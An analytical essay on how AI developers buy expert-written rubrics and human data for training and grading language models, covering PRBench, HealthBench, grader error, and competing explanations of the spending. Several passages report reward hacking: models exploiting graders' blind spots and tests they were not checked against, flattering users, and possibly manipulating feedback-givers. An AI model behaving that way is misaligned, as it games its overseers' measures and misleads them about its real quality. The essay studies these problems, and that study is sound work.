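For those who still have work, the tasks have become harder, while the time allowed has often shrunk. Dzieza interviewed a retail expert who had to invent requests that the model would get wrong when asked for inventory dashboards. Her target time fell from eight hours a task to five, and then to three and a half. She eventually asked other chatbots how to defeat the model, although data firms forbid this because their customers are paying for human expertise. A copywriter found that her new project was almost the same as an earlier one, except that she also had to stump the model, in the same time and for $8 an hour less.

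Developers commonly order a batch, pause to see how it affects the model, then change the specification or the supplier, so the end of a project doesn't always mean the model has mastered the subject. The linguist's falling output is therefore better evidence of a capable model than his months without work.

Models' weaknesses are also uneven. Dzieza notes that a model may answer advanced physics questions and then tell a traveller to change between train lines that don't connect. Longer tasks give models more chances to fail, and much of the work has moved to them. In what Mercor calls world-building, a team of lawyers, bankers or consultants spends days role-playing an office, producing a hundred or more emails, slide decks and forecasts for an invented scenario, such as a mining company considering data centres. A second team uses the documents to write tasks that a model working inside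 the simulated company fails, along with the rubrics for grading them.

Late in 2026, models still scored poorly on some work of this kind. Harvey LAB, a benchmark from Mercor and the legal AI company Harvey, contains 1,749 legal tasks and grades finished documents such as memos. The best score that Mercor listed in November was 27.4 percent, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The same model scored 71.5 percent on Mercor's accounting benchmark. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that models need more training, but the gap between the two scores suggests that tasks models can't do are running out much faster in some professions than in others.

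### How experts write a rubric

Developers keep their training rubrics secret, so the best descriptions come from public benchmarks. Akyürek and colleagues describe how experts wrote the 1,100 tasks in PRBench. Each task begins with a question that the expert, a colleague or a client might ask, and the instructions discourage exam-like questions. In about 30 percent of cases, the expert first talks with a model for several turns to build context. The expert also hints at the relevant jurisdiction where possible, because a legal question without one may have several correct answers.

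The expert then writes between 10 and 30 criteria. The median is 16 for finance and 17 for law. Each criterion covers a single point, has a yes-or-no answer and contains all the information the grader needs. "Explains the tax consequences well" would not meet these requirements, but a criterion that names the correct tax treatment would, because a grader could check for it without knowing tax law. Criteria also can't overlap, so that a model doesn't lose points twice for one mistake.

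Weights run from −10 to +10, excluding zero. To keep them consistent, the expert first chooses one of six levels of importance and then a number within it. A weight of 8 to 10 marks a requirement the answer fails without, 4 to 7 a material improvement, and 1 to 3 an optional one. Negative weights use the same ranges, with −1 to −3 for irrelevant tangents and −8 to −10 for errors that make an answer invalid or harmful. The heaviest weights therefore serve to catch failures, and much of the fine-grained signal comes from the light ones.

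A second expert reviews and edits the work, and an automatic check flags criteria that break the rules. At the end of PRBench's data collection, an independent expert reviewed each criterion and judged 93.9 percent of them valid.

A language model, called the grader, then reads each answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. To choose a grader, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and several models grade the same answers to 101 tasks. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The two experts scored 0.589 with each other. OpenAI's small o4-mini model averaged 0.603 with the experts, about as well as a second expert would have done, and the team chose it because it was cheap.

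If graders mark about half the criteria as met, a kappa of 0.6 means they give the same verdict on roughly 80 criteria in 100. The experts seem to have agreed more readily on what a good answer should contain than on whether a given answer contained it. But the two results aren't strictly comparable, because asking someone to approve a colleague's finished criterion probably encourages agreement.

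### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, applies the same approach to medicine and is the best-known public example. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a version that anyone can run, it contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped develop it. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that some conversations came from language models and others from people trying to expose models' weaknesses. The model under test replies to the last message in each conversation.

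The benchmark has 48,562 different criteria, or roughly ten per conversation. OpenAI's version uses GPT-4.1 to check whether the reply meets each one, according to HTN's *openai introduces healthbench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health ai systems* (2025). The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible, which is the sum of the positive weights. A reply can score below zero if it loses more points than it earns, but the benchmark limits the final average to between 0 and 1.

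About 39 percent of the criteria concern completeness, 33 percent accuracy, and 16 percent awareness of context, such as noticing that the user has left out something important. The rest concern communication and following instructions.

Physicians who wrote their own replies without AI scored only 0.13. The rubrics emphasize completeness, so a doctor who gives the right advice in two sentences will miss many points, and the low score doesn't show that doctors know less medicine than chatbots. But physicians who could use replies from OpenAI's April 2025 models scored 0.48, against 0.49 for the models alone, so they did not improve on the models' work by the rubrics' measure.

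HealthBench Professional, from April 2026, addresses part of this objection. It has 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries, and its score adjusts for reply length (*InclusionMed*, 2026). A version of GPT-5.4 set up for clinicians scored 59.0 out of 100, while physicians' replies scored 43.7, even with unlimited time and internet access (*OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, Becker's). About a third of the cases came from physicians deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses.

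Physicians seem able to specify a better answer than they would normally write. This would explain why developers pay them to write grading criteria as well as model answers. It also means a developer can't judge a rubric by how well its author would score on it.

### Hours and volumes

*Feeding the machine* reports that, according to people who write rubrics, spending ten hours or more on a single one is not unusual. At $90 an hour, a contractor earns $900 for ten hours' work. If the data firm passes on two thirds of its revenue to contractors, as Mercor does, the developer pays about $1,350 for the rubric. People in the industry say developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a training run, containing millions of criteria in total.

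At ten hours and $1,350 each, 100,000 rubrics would take a million hours, or about three weeks of work for all of Mercor's contractors, and cost $135 million. An order of 300,000 would cost about $405 million, or about 40% of the $1 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on all human data in 2025. The biggest orders must therefore include many rubrics that took much less than ten hours.

Public benchmarks show how much the effort varies. *FinEvo-Bench* (2026), a finance benchmark, has 20 groups of six tasks. They took about 1,200 hours to prepare, or about ten hours a task, including the case files and reference answers. For *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts worked on each question in turn, and each earned between $44 and $74 for the reference answer and rubric. The total of $132 to $221 per question is well below the industrial estimate.

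Some teams save time by having a language model write the first draft of their rubrics. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a model generated initial rubrics, experts turned them into detailed criteria, usually 15 to 40 for each task, and at least one more expert reviewed the result. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that people still produced most rubrics, although some companies were trying to have models write them instead.

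Reusing criteria saves time. *FinProBench* (2026) starts with a general rubric for an occupation and adapts it to each task, keeping 60 to 70 percent of the general criteria. It estimates that this cuts the time for each task from about four hours to 35 minutes. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) goes further, with one list of 129 criteria for financial spreadsheets, 93 of which apply to every task.

Besides saving money, shared criteria are easier to test. A team can measure how often the automated grader gets a criterion wrong if it uses that criterion a thousand times, but has almost no data if it uses it once. *MBABench-2.0* points out that OpenAI checked HealthBench's grader criterion by criterion only for the 34 criteria that many conversations share, on which physicians had agreed strongly. OpenAI never did this for the tens of thousands of criteria written for individual conversations, which depend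 most on a specialist's knowledge of the particular case.

### Working out a score

Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. A physician might write five criteria (the example and its weights are invented):

- +10: warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding
- +7: advises asking a doctor or pharmacist before taking a painkiller
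- +5: names acetaminophen as the usual alternative
- +3: lists signs of bleeding to watch for
- −8: says that an occasional ibuprofen is safe

The positive weights add up to 25, so the maximum is 25 points. One answer warns about bleeding and suggests acetaminophen, then adds that an occasional ibuprofen will do no harm. It meets the +10, +5 and −8 criteria and scores (10 + 5 − 8)/25 = 0.28. If the grader misses the ibuprofen remark, the score becomes 15/25 = 0.60.

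A second answer that warns about bleeding, lists the signs and says nothing dangerous scores 13/25 = 0.52. A correct grader ranks it well above the first, but the grader that missed the penalty ranks it below, so training on that grader's scores would favour the dangerous answer.

The single mistake moved the score by 0.32, while listing the signs of bleeding is worth only 0.12. Adding such small criteria can separate answers that would otherwise tie, but the extra precision is useful only if the grader rarely gets the large criteria wrong.

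Adding up the points for each criterion causes a problem even when the grader makes no mistakes. An answer that met all four positive criteria but also called ibuprofen safe would score 17/25 = 0.68, more than the safe but less complete answer. Thoroughness can make up for a dangerous error because both count towards the same total. One remedy is to make some criteria conditions for earning points. In ACE, a Mercor benchmark of consumer tasks, a model must meet a hurdle criterion before it can earn further points, according to Contrary Research. A developer could likewise give a zero to any answer that contains a dangerous recommendation and rank only the acceptable answers by their points.

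The choice of grader also affects real benchmark scores. Inspect Evals ran 250 of HealthBench's hardest conversations with GPT-4o mini, a cheaper grader than OpenAI's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.205, against 0.02 in OpenAI's results, and OpenAI's o1 scored 0.18, against 0.08. The standard errors were about 0.02, too small to explain these gaps. A more lenient grader is the most likely cause, though the runs may have differed in other ways. Yet Inspect Evals found no statistically significant difference in how well three graders agreed with physicians, so graders that look equally accurate overall may still produce quite different scores.

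Longer rubrics reduce the effect of any one mistake. If the grader gets each criterion wrong with probability e, and its mistakes are independent, the standard deviation of the score is

√(e(1 − e) × sum of squared weights) / maximum score

If the grader misjudges each criterion with probability e = 0.2, close to the rate of disagreement in PRBench, the random error in a score on the warfarin rubric is 0.25. With 17 criteria of equal positive weight, this error falls to about 0.10. But two answers that differ on just one of those criteria are only 0.06 apart, and the grader's mistakes reduce the expected gap to about 0.035. The random error in the difference between their scores is about 0.14, four times the expected gap.

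A developer can still detect a difference this small by averaging over many tasks. If one model really is better than another by one criterion in every task, it takes about 60 tasks for the average gap to reach twice its standard error. This is one reason to order rubrics in bulk even when the scores on each are imprecise. But averaging reduces only random errors. If the grader regularly overlooks reassuring remarks like the one about ibuprofen, adding 10,000 rubrics won't correct the error.

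## Two opposed readings: buying despite unreliability, or buying reliability

Developers order rubrics in bulk even though graders make mistakes. One explanation is that competition pushes each developer to buy the finest scores available, whether or not anyone has shown they are reliable. The opposite explanation is that the older data was unreliable, and developers are now paying more for judgments they can trust.

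### The argument from competition

Customers choose between models partly on visible quality, such as benchmark scores and how useful the answers seem in a trial. When models often made gross errors, a developer could get ahead by removing them. Once those errors are rare, good models differ mostly in small ways, and further progress depends on knowing which of two acceptable answers is slightly better.

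Even a poor signal helps with this at first. Suppose a model writes eight replies to a prompt, and the developer trains it towards the one with the highest score. If the scores and the replies' true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the chosen reply beats the model's average reply by an expected

1.42 × ρ standard deviations of quality

The best of eight random draws lies, on average, 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the reply with the highest score still gains 0.28 standard deviations when the score's correlation with quality is only 0.2, which makes the chosen reply better than about 61 percent of the model's replies on average. A developer that used human oversight only to catch serious failures would miss this gain, because it would give all eight replies the same score if they were all acceptable.

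Rivalry makes the purchase hard to refuse. Suppose, with invented figures, that two equal developers can each buy fine-grained data for $200 million a year, and that a developer with the data takes $500 million of sales from one without it. Buying leaves a developer $300 million better off whether or not its rival buys, because it spends $200 million to either gain $500 million of sales or avoid losing them. Both therefore buy, their sales stay the same, and each is $200 million worse off than if neither had bought. Neither needs proof that the data is reliable, as long as it probably raises scores.

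The gain may not last. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the research, high scores go with real quality early in training. Later, training pushes the model towards outputs unlike those the score was built on, and superficial features start to dominate. The blog post *We need to RL less* proposes that developers give up the last few percent of improvement, hypothesising that pursuing it produces models that do whatever scores well with the grader. But a developer that stopped early while its rivals carried on could fall behind on visible quality.

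### A strong claim and a weaker one

This argument could support the strong claim that buyers would pay just as much for scores they knew to be unreliable, or the weaker claim that buyers would prefer reliable scores but buy before anyone has shown that the scores are reliable.

The formula counts against the strong claim. The gain is proportional to ρ, and random disagreement between judges lowers ρ. Even a developer that cared only about beating its rivals would gain three times as much with a correlation of 0.6 as with 0.2, and nothing from pure noise, so competition gives it a reason to pay for reliability.

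Competition gives developers much less reason to worry about a shared error, one that many judges make in the same direction. If doctors and customers both prefer confident answers, a score that favours confidence will make the model look better to customers, even when the confidence is misplaced. A purely competitive developer might therefore pay well for reliable judges who have the same blind spots as its customers. This is a more plausible worry than that developers don't care about reliability at all.

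Nobody appears to have defended the strong claim in print. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have written much about competitive pressure and flawed feedback, but their arguments support the weaker claim at most. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra imagines a company that races to build the most powerful model it can and takes only basic safety measures. She makes both assumptions to simplify the argument, not as predictions, although she expects every developer to feel some pressure to keep up. One of the basic measures she lists is hiring more thoughtful and better-informed people to give feedback, and letting them think for longer. Even a company that is careless about takeover risk might therefore pay for better judges. Cotra worries that the model would then learn to manipulate them.

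A year later, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warned that competition forces developers to trade off competitiveness against caution. They also expected cost constraints to make companies cut corners, for example by taking free data from their products' users. That expectation fits poorly with paying specialists $90 an hour, though a company can do both. More relevantly, they thought fine-grained feedback might improve reward models at a higher price, but described it as neither well studied nor widely adopted. Developers have since adopted it on a huge scale, though the claim that they did so before it was well studied has weaker support.

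Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that commercial pressure favours training on people's approval, which produces models that flatter their users. But they add that developers later treat the flattery as a defect, which suggests developers aren't indifferent to it. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research suspects that the misalignment comes mainly from the way developers grade tasks that are hard to check. Another post, *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, reports the view that developers have trained on very poor environments because they couldn't find enough decent ones quickly. This fits the weaker claim almost exactly, since it implies that developers would have bought better environments had they been available.

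The statement closest to indifference comes from an anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts. The participant expects market forces to push firms to release models even when the firms privately think outsized harms are probable. But this is one person's forecast, and it is about releasing models, not buying data.

The argument from competition also depends on inferring a motive from spending. A developer that spends $1 billion on data with no published evidence of reliability may be indifferent to reliability, may be in a hurry, or may have private evidence that the data works, from seeing how each batch affects the model.

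### Chen's case for better judges

Surge's Edwin Chen argues that the old data was bad because the wrong people produced it. In *Feeding the machine*, he calls the vendors he dealt with at large technology companies "body shops" that used growing numbers of poorly paid people to make up for their lack of relevant knowledge.

Adding more raters can't always make up for their lack of expertise. Suppose each layperson has a 70 percent chance of preferring a fluent but wrong diagnosis to a correct one. A panel of 11 laypeople, voting independently, will choose the wrong diagnosis about 92 percent of the time, because when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. A single doctor who is wrong 20 percent of the time is far more useful. Kazeev and Phan make the same objection to RLHF with non-expert raters.

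Surge charges more than its rivals, and Fortson (2025), in *The army of fact-checkers marking AI's homework*, largely attributes its sales to this premium. Surge pays its workers $20 to $500 an hour, depending on their skills. Chen told Fortson that Surge had built systems to find the best people and remove bad ones. He also said, "we can actually measure whether or not the quality is improving". Nick Heiner, who runs reinforcement learning at Surge, compared ordinary data to a million hours of practice on a mini-golf course, and Surge's data to a million hours at Pebble Beach with a coach.

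These are claims by people selling data, and Fortson's article gives no results from Surge's measurements. *Surge* (Chen, 2020), which announced the company, already advertised "obsessively high-quality" labels, when the company was selling everything from image recognition to phone calls that gathered business information. Chen's competitors make similar claims about themselves. Brendan Foody of Mercor dismisses Surge and Scale as legacy crowdsourcers. Chen, Foody and Handshake's Garrett Lord all say that Scale had quality problems even before Meta invested in it.

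A higher price doesn't show which reading is right, because a cardiologist's rate depends largely on what cardiologists can earn elsewhere. The developer pays the same hourly rate for careful and hasty grading. Price is good evidence of quality only when buyers can detect bad work and stop paying for it.

Chen also rejects the most obvious test of reliability, agreement between annotators, for complex work such as poetry and mathematics. He explains why in an interview with Weights & Biases, according to the description of *The startup powering the data behind AGI*. He has a point. If four mathematicians approve a proof and a fifth finds a real flaw in it, the fifth is right, and two excellent poets may have different tastes. But a buyer who accepts this needs some other evidence that the grades are good. A computer can sometimes check a mathematical proof, but it's much harder to say what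 the evidence would be for poetry.

### Replacing preferences with criteria

The change from preference comparisons to rubrics is better evidence that buyers want reliability, because it doesn't depend on sellers' claims about themselves. A developer that didn't mind errors could have kept buying cheap comparisons.

Casper and colleagues give an example of what comparisons miss. An evaluator always values one type of output at 1. The evaluator values a second type at 10 in 40 percent of cases, but overlooks its merits and values it at 0 in the other 60 percent. The second type averages 4 but loses 60 percent of the comparisons, so training would favour the first. A rubric can name the merit that evaluators overlook, so that every grader looks for it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a large review of AI risks, cites research in which more detailed feedback improved human oversight,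 though it took more time and effort.

But a rubric is a finer signal than a comparison, so developers would also buy rubrics if the argument from competition is right. Aakash Sabharwal, Scale's vice-president of engineering, told The Verge that when a model performs a task such as sending an email, it is important to check more than one action. Extra checks may catch a model that reached the right result by a bad route, and they also distinguish more finely between models that all sent the email. A developer could want them for either reason or both.

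Explicit criteria also introduce their own errors. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that workers with several tasks shift their effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this result to models, and argues that a model must do the same whenever true quality has more dimensions than the evaluation covers.

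The paper also argues that the problem worsens as models use more tools, because the number of tool combinations grows faster than people can write checks. Ten tools form 45 possible pairs and 20 tools form 190, not counting larger combinations. If the number of checks also doubles, the share of pairs they cover still falls by more than half.

*SpecBench* (2026) found such a gap in programming, where coding agents did well on visible tests of individual features but worse on hidden tests that combined those features as real use does. The gap was smaller for stronger models, but none eliminated it. The visible tests were reliable, in that the same code would get the same result every time, but they overstated the code's quality. A buyer can therefore pay for more checkable judgments and get them without getting an accurate measure of the work.

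At least one large developer apparently still found preference comparisons useful for open-ended tasks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes how ByteDance trained its model Seed1.5 Thinking with automatic checks on verifiable tasks and with a reward model that compares pairs of answers on open-ended ones.

### What a bad task costs

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that computing has become so expensive that a developer loses money by using it on poor tasks. This argument doesn't require buyers to value reliability for its own sake. The three authors work at Mechanize, a start-up that sells training environments.

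In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues estimated that a typical attempt at a frontier task used around 100,000 tokens. They assumed that a model attempts each task 64 times, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1, and priced the computing at $15 per million output tokens, the rate xAI then charged for Grok 4. At that rate, computing costs $96 per task for one training run, or $480 if the developer uses the task five times, which fits their advice that spending much less than $500 on a task was inefficient.

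They expected attempts to grow to 500,000 tokens within about a year. The cost would then be

500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480 per run

or $2,400 over five runs. They therefore predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task and prefer hand-crafted tasks to cheap ones that software or low-paid contractors produce in bulk. The ten-hour rubrics that cost a developer roughly $1,350 are of the same order, although a rubric is only one part of a task.

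The same figures give a rough estimate of what reliability is worth. Suppose 10 percent of a vendor's tasks have graders so faulty that the model learns nothing from its attempts. The developer would waste an average of $240 of computing per task, so it should be willing to pay up to $240 more per task to a vendor with no faulty graders, and more if the faulty graders teach the model something harmful. Even a developer interested only in beating its rivals would have a financial reason to avoid unreliable data.

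The size of that reason is uncertain. Erdil and colleagues treat Grok 4's price as the true cost of computing because xAI could have sold the same capacity to customers. That assumption holds only if there were enough customers at that price. If the true cost were a third as much, the $2,400 would fall to $800, and the value of avoiding faulty graders would fall to $80.

Erdil and colleagues argue that data and computing are complements, so a developer that spends heavily on one should spend heavily on the other. This conclusion also needs a further assumption, because complements don't need equal budgets. Suppose the value of a training run is D^a × C^b, where D is spending on data and C is spending on computing. A developer with a fixed budget then does best when D/C = a/b. If b is ten times a, a developer should spend $240 on data for a task that uses $2,400 of computing. The two budgets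 should still grow together, as Erdil and colleagues predict, but their essay doesn't establish the ratio between them.

Finally, quality in their essay includes how informative and varied the tasks are, as well as how accurately they are graded, so a developer that pays $2,000 for a task may be paying for its difficulty or novelty. Mechanize also sells the kind of task the essay recommends, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there.

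### One score for conflicting values

The argument so far assumes that each answer has a true quality, which a judge may get right or wrong. Joelle Pineau, the chief AI officer of Cohere, doubts this. She previously led Meta's Fundamental AI Research team, according to the University of Ottawa's *Joëlle Pineau*. She told The Verge that people in the field seem to believe that specifying a single reward function would let them train a model to do what they want. Reinforcement learning needs one such function, she said, but is not very good at finding solutions when conflicting values must coexist. She thinks the field may need a very different paradigm.

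Suppose, for example, that a lawyer scores three drafts of a contract from 0 to 10, first on how well they protect the client and then on how likely the other side is to sign. One draft gets 10 and 0, another gets 0 and 10, and a compromise gets 4 and 4. Most clients would want the compromise. But if a rubric adds the two scores with weights w and 1 − w, the compromise always gets 4 and one of the other drafts always gets at least 5, so no choice of weights makes the compromise win.

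One reply is to stop adding up the marks. If a draft must get at least 3 on both counts, only the compromise qualifies. Kazeev and Phan recommend this structure for AI models in general, with competence as the objective and accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as limits that a model may not trade away. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert describe multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which a system assesses each action separately against several goals, such as making money and avoiding damage to its environment. A well-chosen single reward can also favor the compromise. For example, scoring each draft by the lower of its two marks gives 0, 0 and 4. Pineau's objection is therefore strong against weighted sums but weaker against single rewards in general.

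Rubrics can also vary with the circumstances. HealthBench uses different criteria for different conversations instead of one rule for all of medicine. A legal rubric could likewise specify a cautious client in one task and a client desperate to close the deal in another.

The objection still holds when people disagree despite knowing all the facts. Two partners in a law firm may read the same file and differ over how much risk the client should accept, and a minimum mark of 3 for protection would only build one partner's view into the rubric. Casper and colleagues point out that current methods treat such differences between evaluators as noise, so the majority view wins. Hiring better lawyers won't remove the disagreement, because neither partner has made a mistake. A developer can make the grades more consistent by telling every lawyer to apply the same standard, but it is then paying them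 to follow instructions, and their agreement is no longer evidence that the standard is right.

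## A third reading: buying coverage of more tasks

The arguments about competition and reliability both concern how well people grade a given kind of work. But spending could also grow because a model that learns one kind of work gets little better at others, so developers have to buy data for each. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, uses the term "data coverage" for data on knowledge and skills that a developer's dataset doesn't yet contain. One example is a step-by-step record of an expert building a financial model in Excel, when the developer previously had only finished spreadsheets.

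Wider coverage can raise spending without any change in how finely people grade. Suppose a developer wants a model to do 10,000 kinds of task, and each dataset it buys improves the model on 100 of them. The developer needs 100 datasets. If each dataset helps with only 10 tasks, it needs 1,000, and the bill is ten times as large even if every grade is pass or fail.

An order from the smart-mattress maker Eight Sleep is an extreme case. The company wanted its beds to detect snoring, which existing models did poorly. It hired the data firm Centaur AI, which enlisted more than 50,000 people to label snores, according to *Feeding the machine*. The labels needed to teach models this skill were presumably about as coarse as labels can be.

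### The case for narrow transfer

Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign who worked with Zhu on the comparison of data and computing costs, predicts that getting high-quality human data in each field will be the main bottleneck for AI. He told The Verge that if developers were right about where they are heading, the need for human data would fall as performance rose. Instead, they are spending more than ever, and the improvements come from datasets made for increasingly specific uses. Kang concludes that AI looks more like a normal technology, such as the steam engine, and that companies will have to buy new data whenever they want to automate a task and again when the way of doing it changes. He suspects that developers publicise their data centres more than their data budgets because the budgets would undermine what they tell investors.

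Brendan Foody explains Mercor's sales in much the same way. Reinforcement learning, he says, has "a limited generalization radius", so developers need tests for everything they want a model to do well. To produce rubrics for consulting, he would list the industries a firm works in, then the types of consulting in each, then the types of report. With 20 industries, 10 types of consulting and 15 types of report (invented figures), there would be 3,000 combinations. Writing 30 rubrics for each would produce 90,000, which is within the range that developers reportedly order for one training run.

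Will DePue makes the most ambitious version of the argument. He thinks today's models would be as good at legal advice, accounting and many medical tasks as they are at software engineering if developers had equally good data for those tasks. He also expects each additional dataset to become more valuable as models improve. An employer still needs a person if a model can do only 99 percent of a job, so data for the last 1 percent may justify a price that once seemed absurd. This is much of his case for spending of more than $100 billion a year by 2030.

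Coverage alone could cost that much. Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens for four months. If a developer paid them all $90 an hour for full-time work, covering one job would cost about $62 million and covering 1,600 jobs about $100 billion, before any grading. But DePue's forecast also includes licences for private archives and corporate records, so annotators would receive only part of the money.

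Foody sells the data that developers would need if the radius were narrow. DePue, who used to work at OpenAI, says from personal experience that quality control varies massively, which suggests he has dealt with data firms as a customer. Kang is an academic, but his evidence is mostly the spending itself, which would also rise if developers wanted finer or more reliable grades.

Software engineering is the field in most demand, although models are already better at it than at almost any other profession. This fits the coverage reading poorly, because a developer that mainly wanted new skills would spend most where it had least data. Software engineering may involve so many different skills that developers still need wide coverage of it, or they may be spending much of the money on more depth in a field they already cover. DePue allows for both, since he wants far more coding data and hard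 maths problems as well as data from fields that nobody has recorded.

The idea that coarse signals can be enough has better support. According to 张's Chinese-language account, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, discussed the success of reinforcement learning in September 2026. He said that training by imitation makes a model match every token of an example, so the few important ones are lost among the rest. In reinforcement learning, the model receives only a single bit, whether its answer was right, which he said is much easier to learn from. If Millidge is right, a developer might gain more from adding a field where it can tell right answers from wrong ones than from getting finer grades in a field it already covers. But for legal or financial work, it may need specialists even to judge whether an answer is right.

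In the same discussion, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman said that post-training teams need many people because humans have to decide how a model should behave in countless situations. Even a model that had mastered every profession would still need this kind of coverage.

### What Patel infers from the spending

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) discussed the same purchases in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Developers were paying a whole supply chain of firms to teach models to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, as people do, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) isn't imminent if they won't. By AGI he means something like AI that could completely automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs.

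Patel quotes Millidge, who compared the purchases to the era of expert systems, when specialists were paid to turn their reasoning into code. Millidge took the effort involved as a sign that models lack the core of learning that AGI would need.

Patel's example is a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only resembles one. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model to do this. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a biologist has many other small tasks that vary by place and by day. Building separate training for each would cost more than it saved.

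One objection is that developers only need to build a superhuman AI researcher, which could then work out how to make models learn like people. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could do this. He adds that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides, so developers who provide such training must expect models to need it for the tasks themselves. Another objection is that teaching a skill once and copying it is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. Patel agrees about browsers and other common tools, but thinks most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to one company.

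Developers sell products as well as doing research, and customers will pay now for a model that makes good slides. This weakens the point about slides. Patel himself made the economic argument in June 2026, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He wrote that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts to teach, and that a model may attempt a task hundreds or thousands of times where a student would practise it once or twice. But a developer can spread the cost over billions of uses, so even very inefficient training can be profitable.

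Suppose the data for a skill costs $20 million and brings in $2 million a month. It pays for itself in ten months, so a developer that expected human-like learners in two years would still buy it. The purchases therefore show only that developers don't expect such learners before the data has paid for itself, which is a much weaker conclusion than Patel's.

### Greenblatt's reply

In the introduction to the podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, Patel also said that human expert data underlies most of today's AI progress. He debated Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, in the episode, and Greenblatt later explained his disagreement in more detail. Greenblatt estimated that AI progress would be less than 25 percent slower if each company's spending on experts who label or create individual pieces of data were fixed at about $100 million a year.

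His main reason is that developers spend much more on researchers, and especially on computing for experiments. OpenAI's reported budgets allow a rough test. Suppose the rate of progress is

D^a × R^(1 − a)

where D is spending on expert data and R is all other research spending. As in the earlier formula for data and computing, the best share of the budget to spend on data is then a. For OpenAI's planned $1 billion, that share was about 5 percent. Cutting the $1 billion to $100 million would multiply the rate of progress by 0.1^0.05, or about 0.89, an 11 percent slowdown. If OpenAI actually spent $2 billion, the share would be about 10.5 percent and the cut twentyfold, and progress would slow by about 27 percent. Greenblatt's figure is therefore plausible, though near the edge if spending was at the higher level.

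The formula assumes that more computing or more researchers can partly make up for missing data. Kang, Foody and DePue would presumably deny this for many professions. If only a lawyer's judgment can teach a model to draft contracts, a larger experiment budget won't help much. Greenblatt's estimate therefore depends on how easily developers can replace the experts.

He gives several reasons to think they can. He argues that AI is especially good at speeding up data production, and that better models and research on environments have improved training environments more than spending on human labour has. He also thinks most annotation requires good general judgment rather than more knowledge than the model has. The retail expert who used chatbots to help defeat a model is a small piece of evidence for his view. But developers pay specialists several times what they pay generalists, which would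 be odd if good general judgment were enough.

Greenblatt also thinks skills transfer fairly well between fields. He says Anthropic doesn't seem to be hiring large numbers of mathematicians and security experts to label data, yet its models keep improving in both fields. DePue gives nearly the opposite account, attributing OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity to dedicated research teams that focused on collecting training text, tasks and environments. The two accounts may be compatible, because a research team can build thousands of security tasks without paying an outside expert to grade any of them. But programs can check much of the work in mathematics and security, so neither field is a good test of whether models can learn law or consulting without specialists.

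Greenblatt's weakest claim is that spending on data isn't growing very fast. The data firms' revenues have risen quickly. But spending that started as a small share of the budget can still be a small share after growing fast.

Some of the dispute comes from the word "data". Greenblatt separates payments to experts from research into better ways of producing and choosing data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of model designs and public web datasets from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest scale they tried, newer datasets were equivalent to a 12-fold increase in computing, and newer model designs to a 3.7-fold increase. The datasets improved through wider collection and better filtering, including software that predicts which pages will help a model. Engineers can do this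 without hiring experts, so data could be the main source of progress while payments to experts contribute little. Patel and Han add that filtering may matter less for large models, which have more room for low-quality text.

Patel's June essay also argues for the importance of data by noting that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Rivals can copy data by collecting a model's answers, he says, but they can't copy its training methods that way. But a model's answers reflect its training methods as well as its data, so a rival that trains on them would pick up some of the model's skill whether that skill came from better data or better algorithms.

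Greenblatt's estimate looks reasonable for AI progress in general but may be too low for particular professions. At the $1,350 estimated earlier for a rubric that takes ten hours to write, $100 million would buy about 74,000 rubrics. A developer could spend all of it on software and AI research, the fields that contribute most to building the next model, and none on law or accounting. General progress might barely slow, even as the model fell well behind its rivals at drafting contracts. Developers could therefore be buying coverage mainly to sell more products, even if most of it does little for AI research.

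### Whether algorithmic progress includes better data

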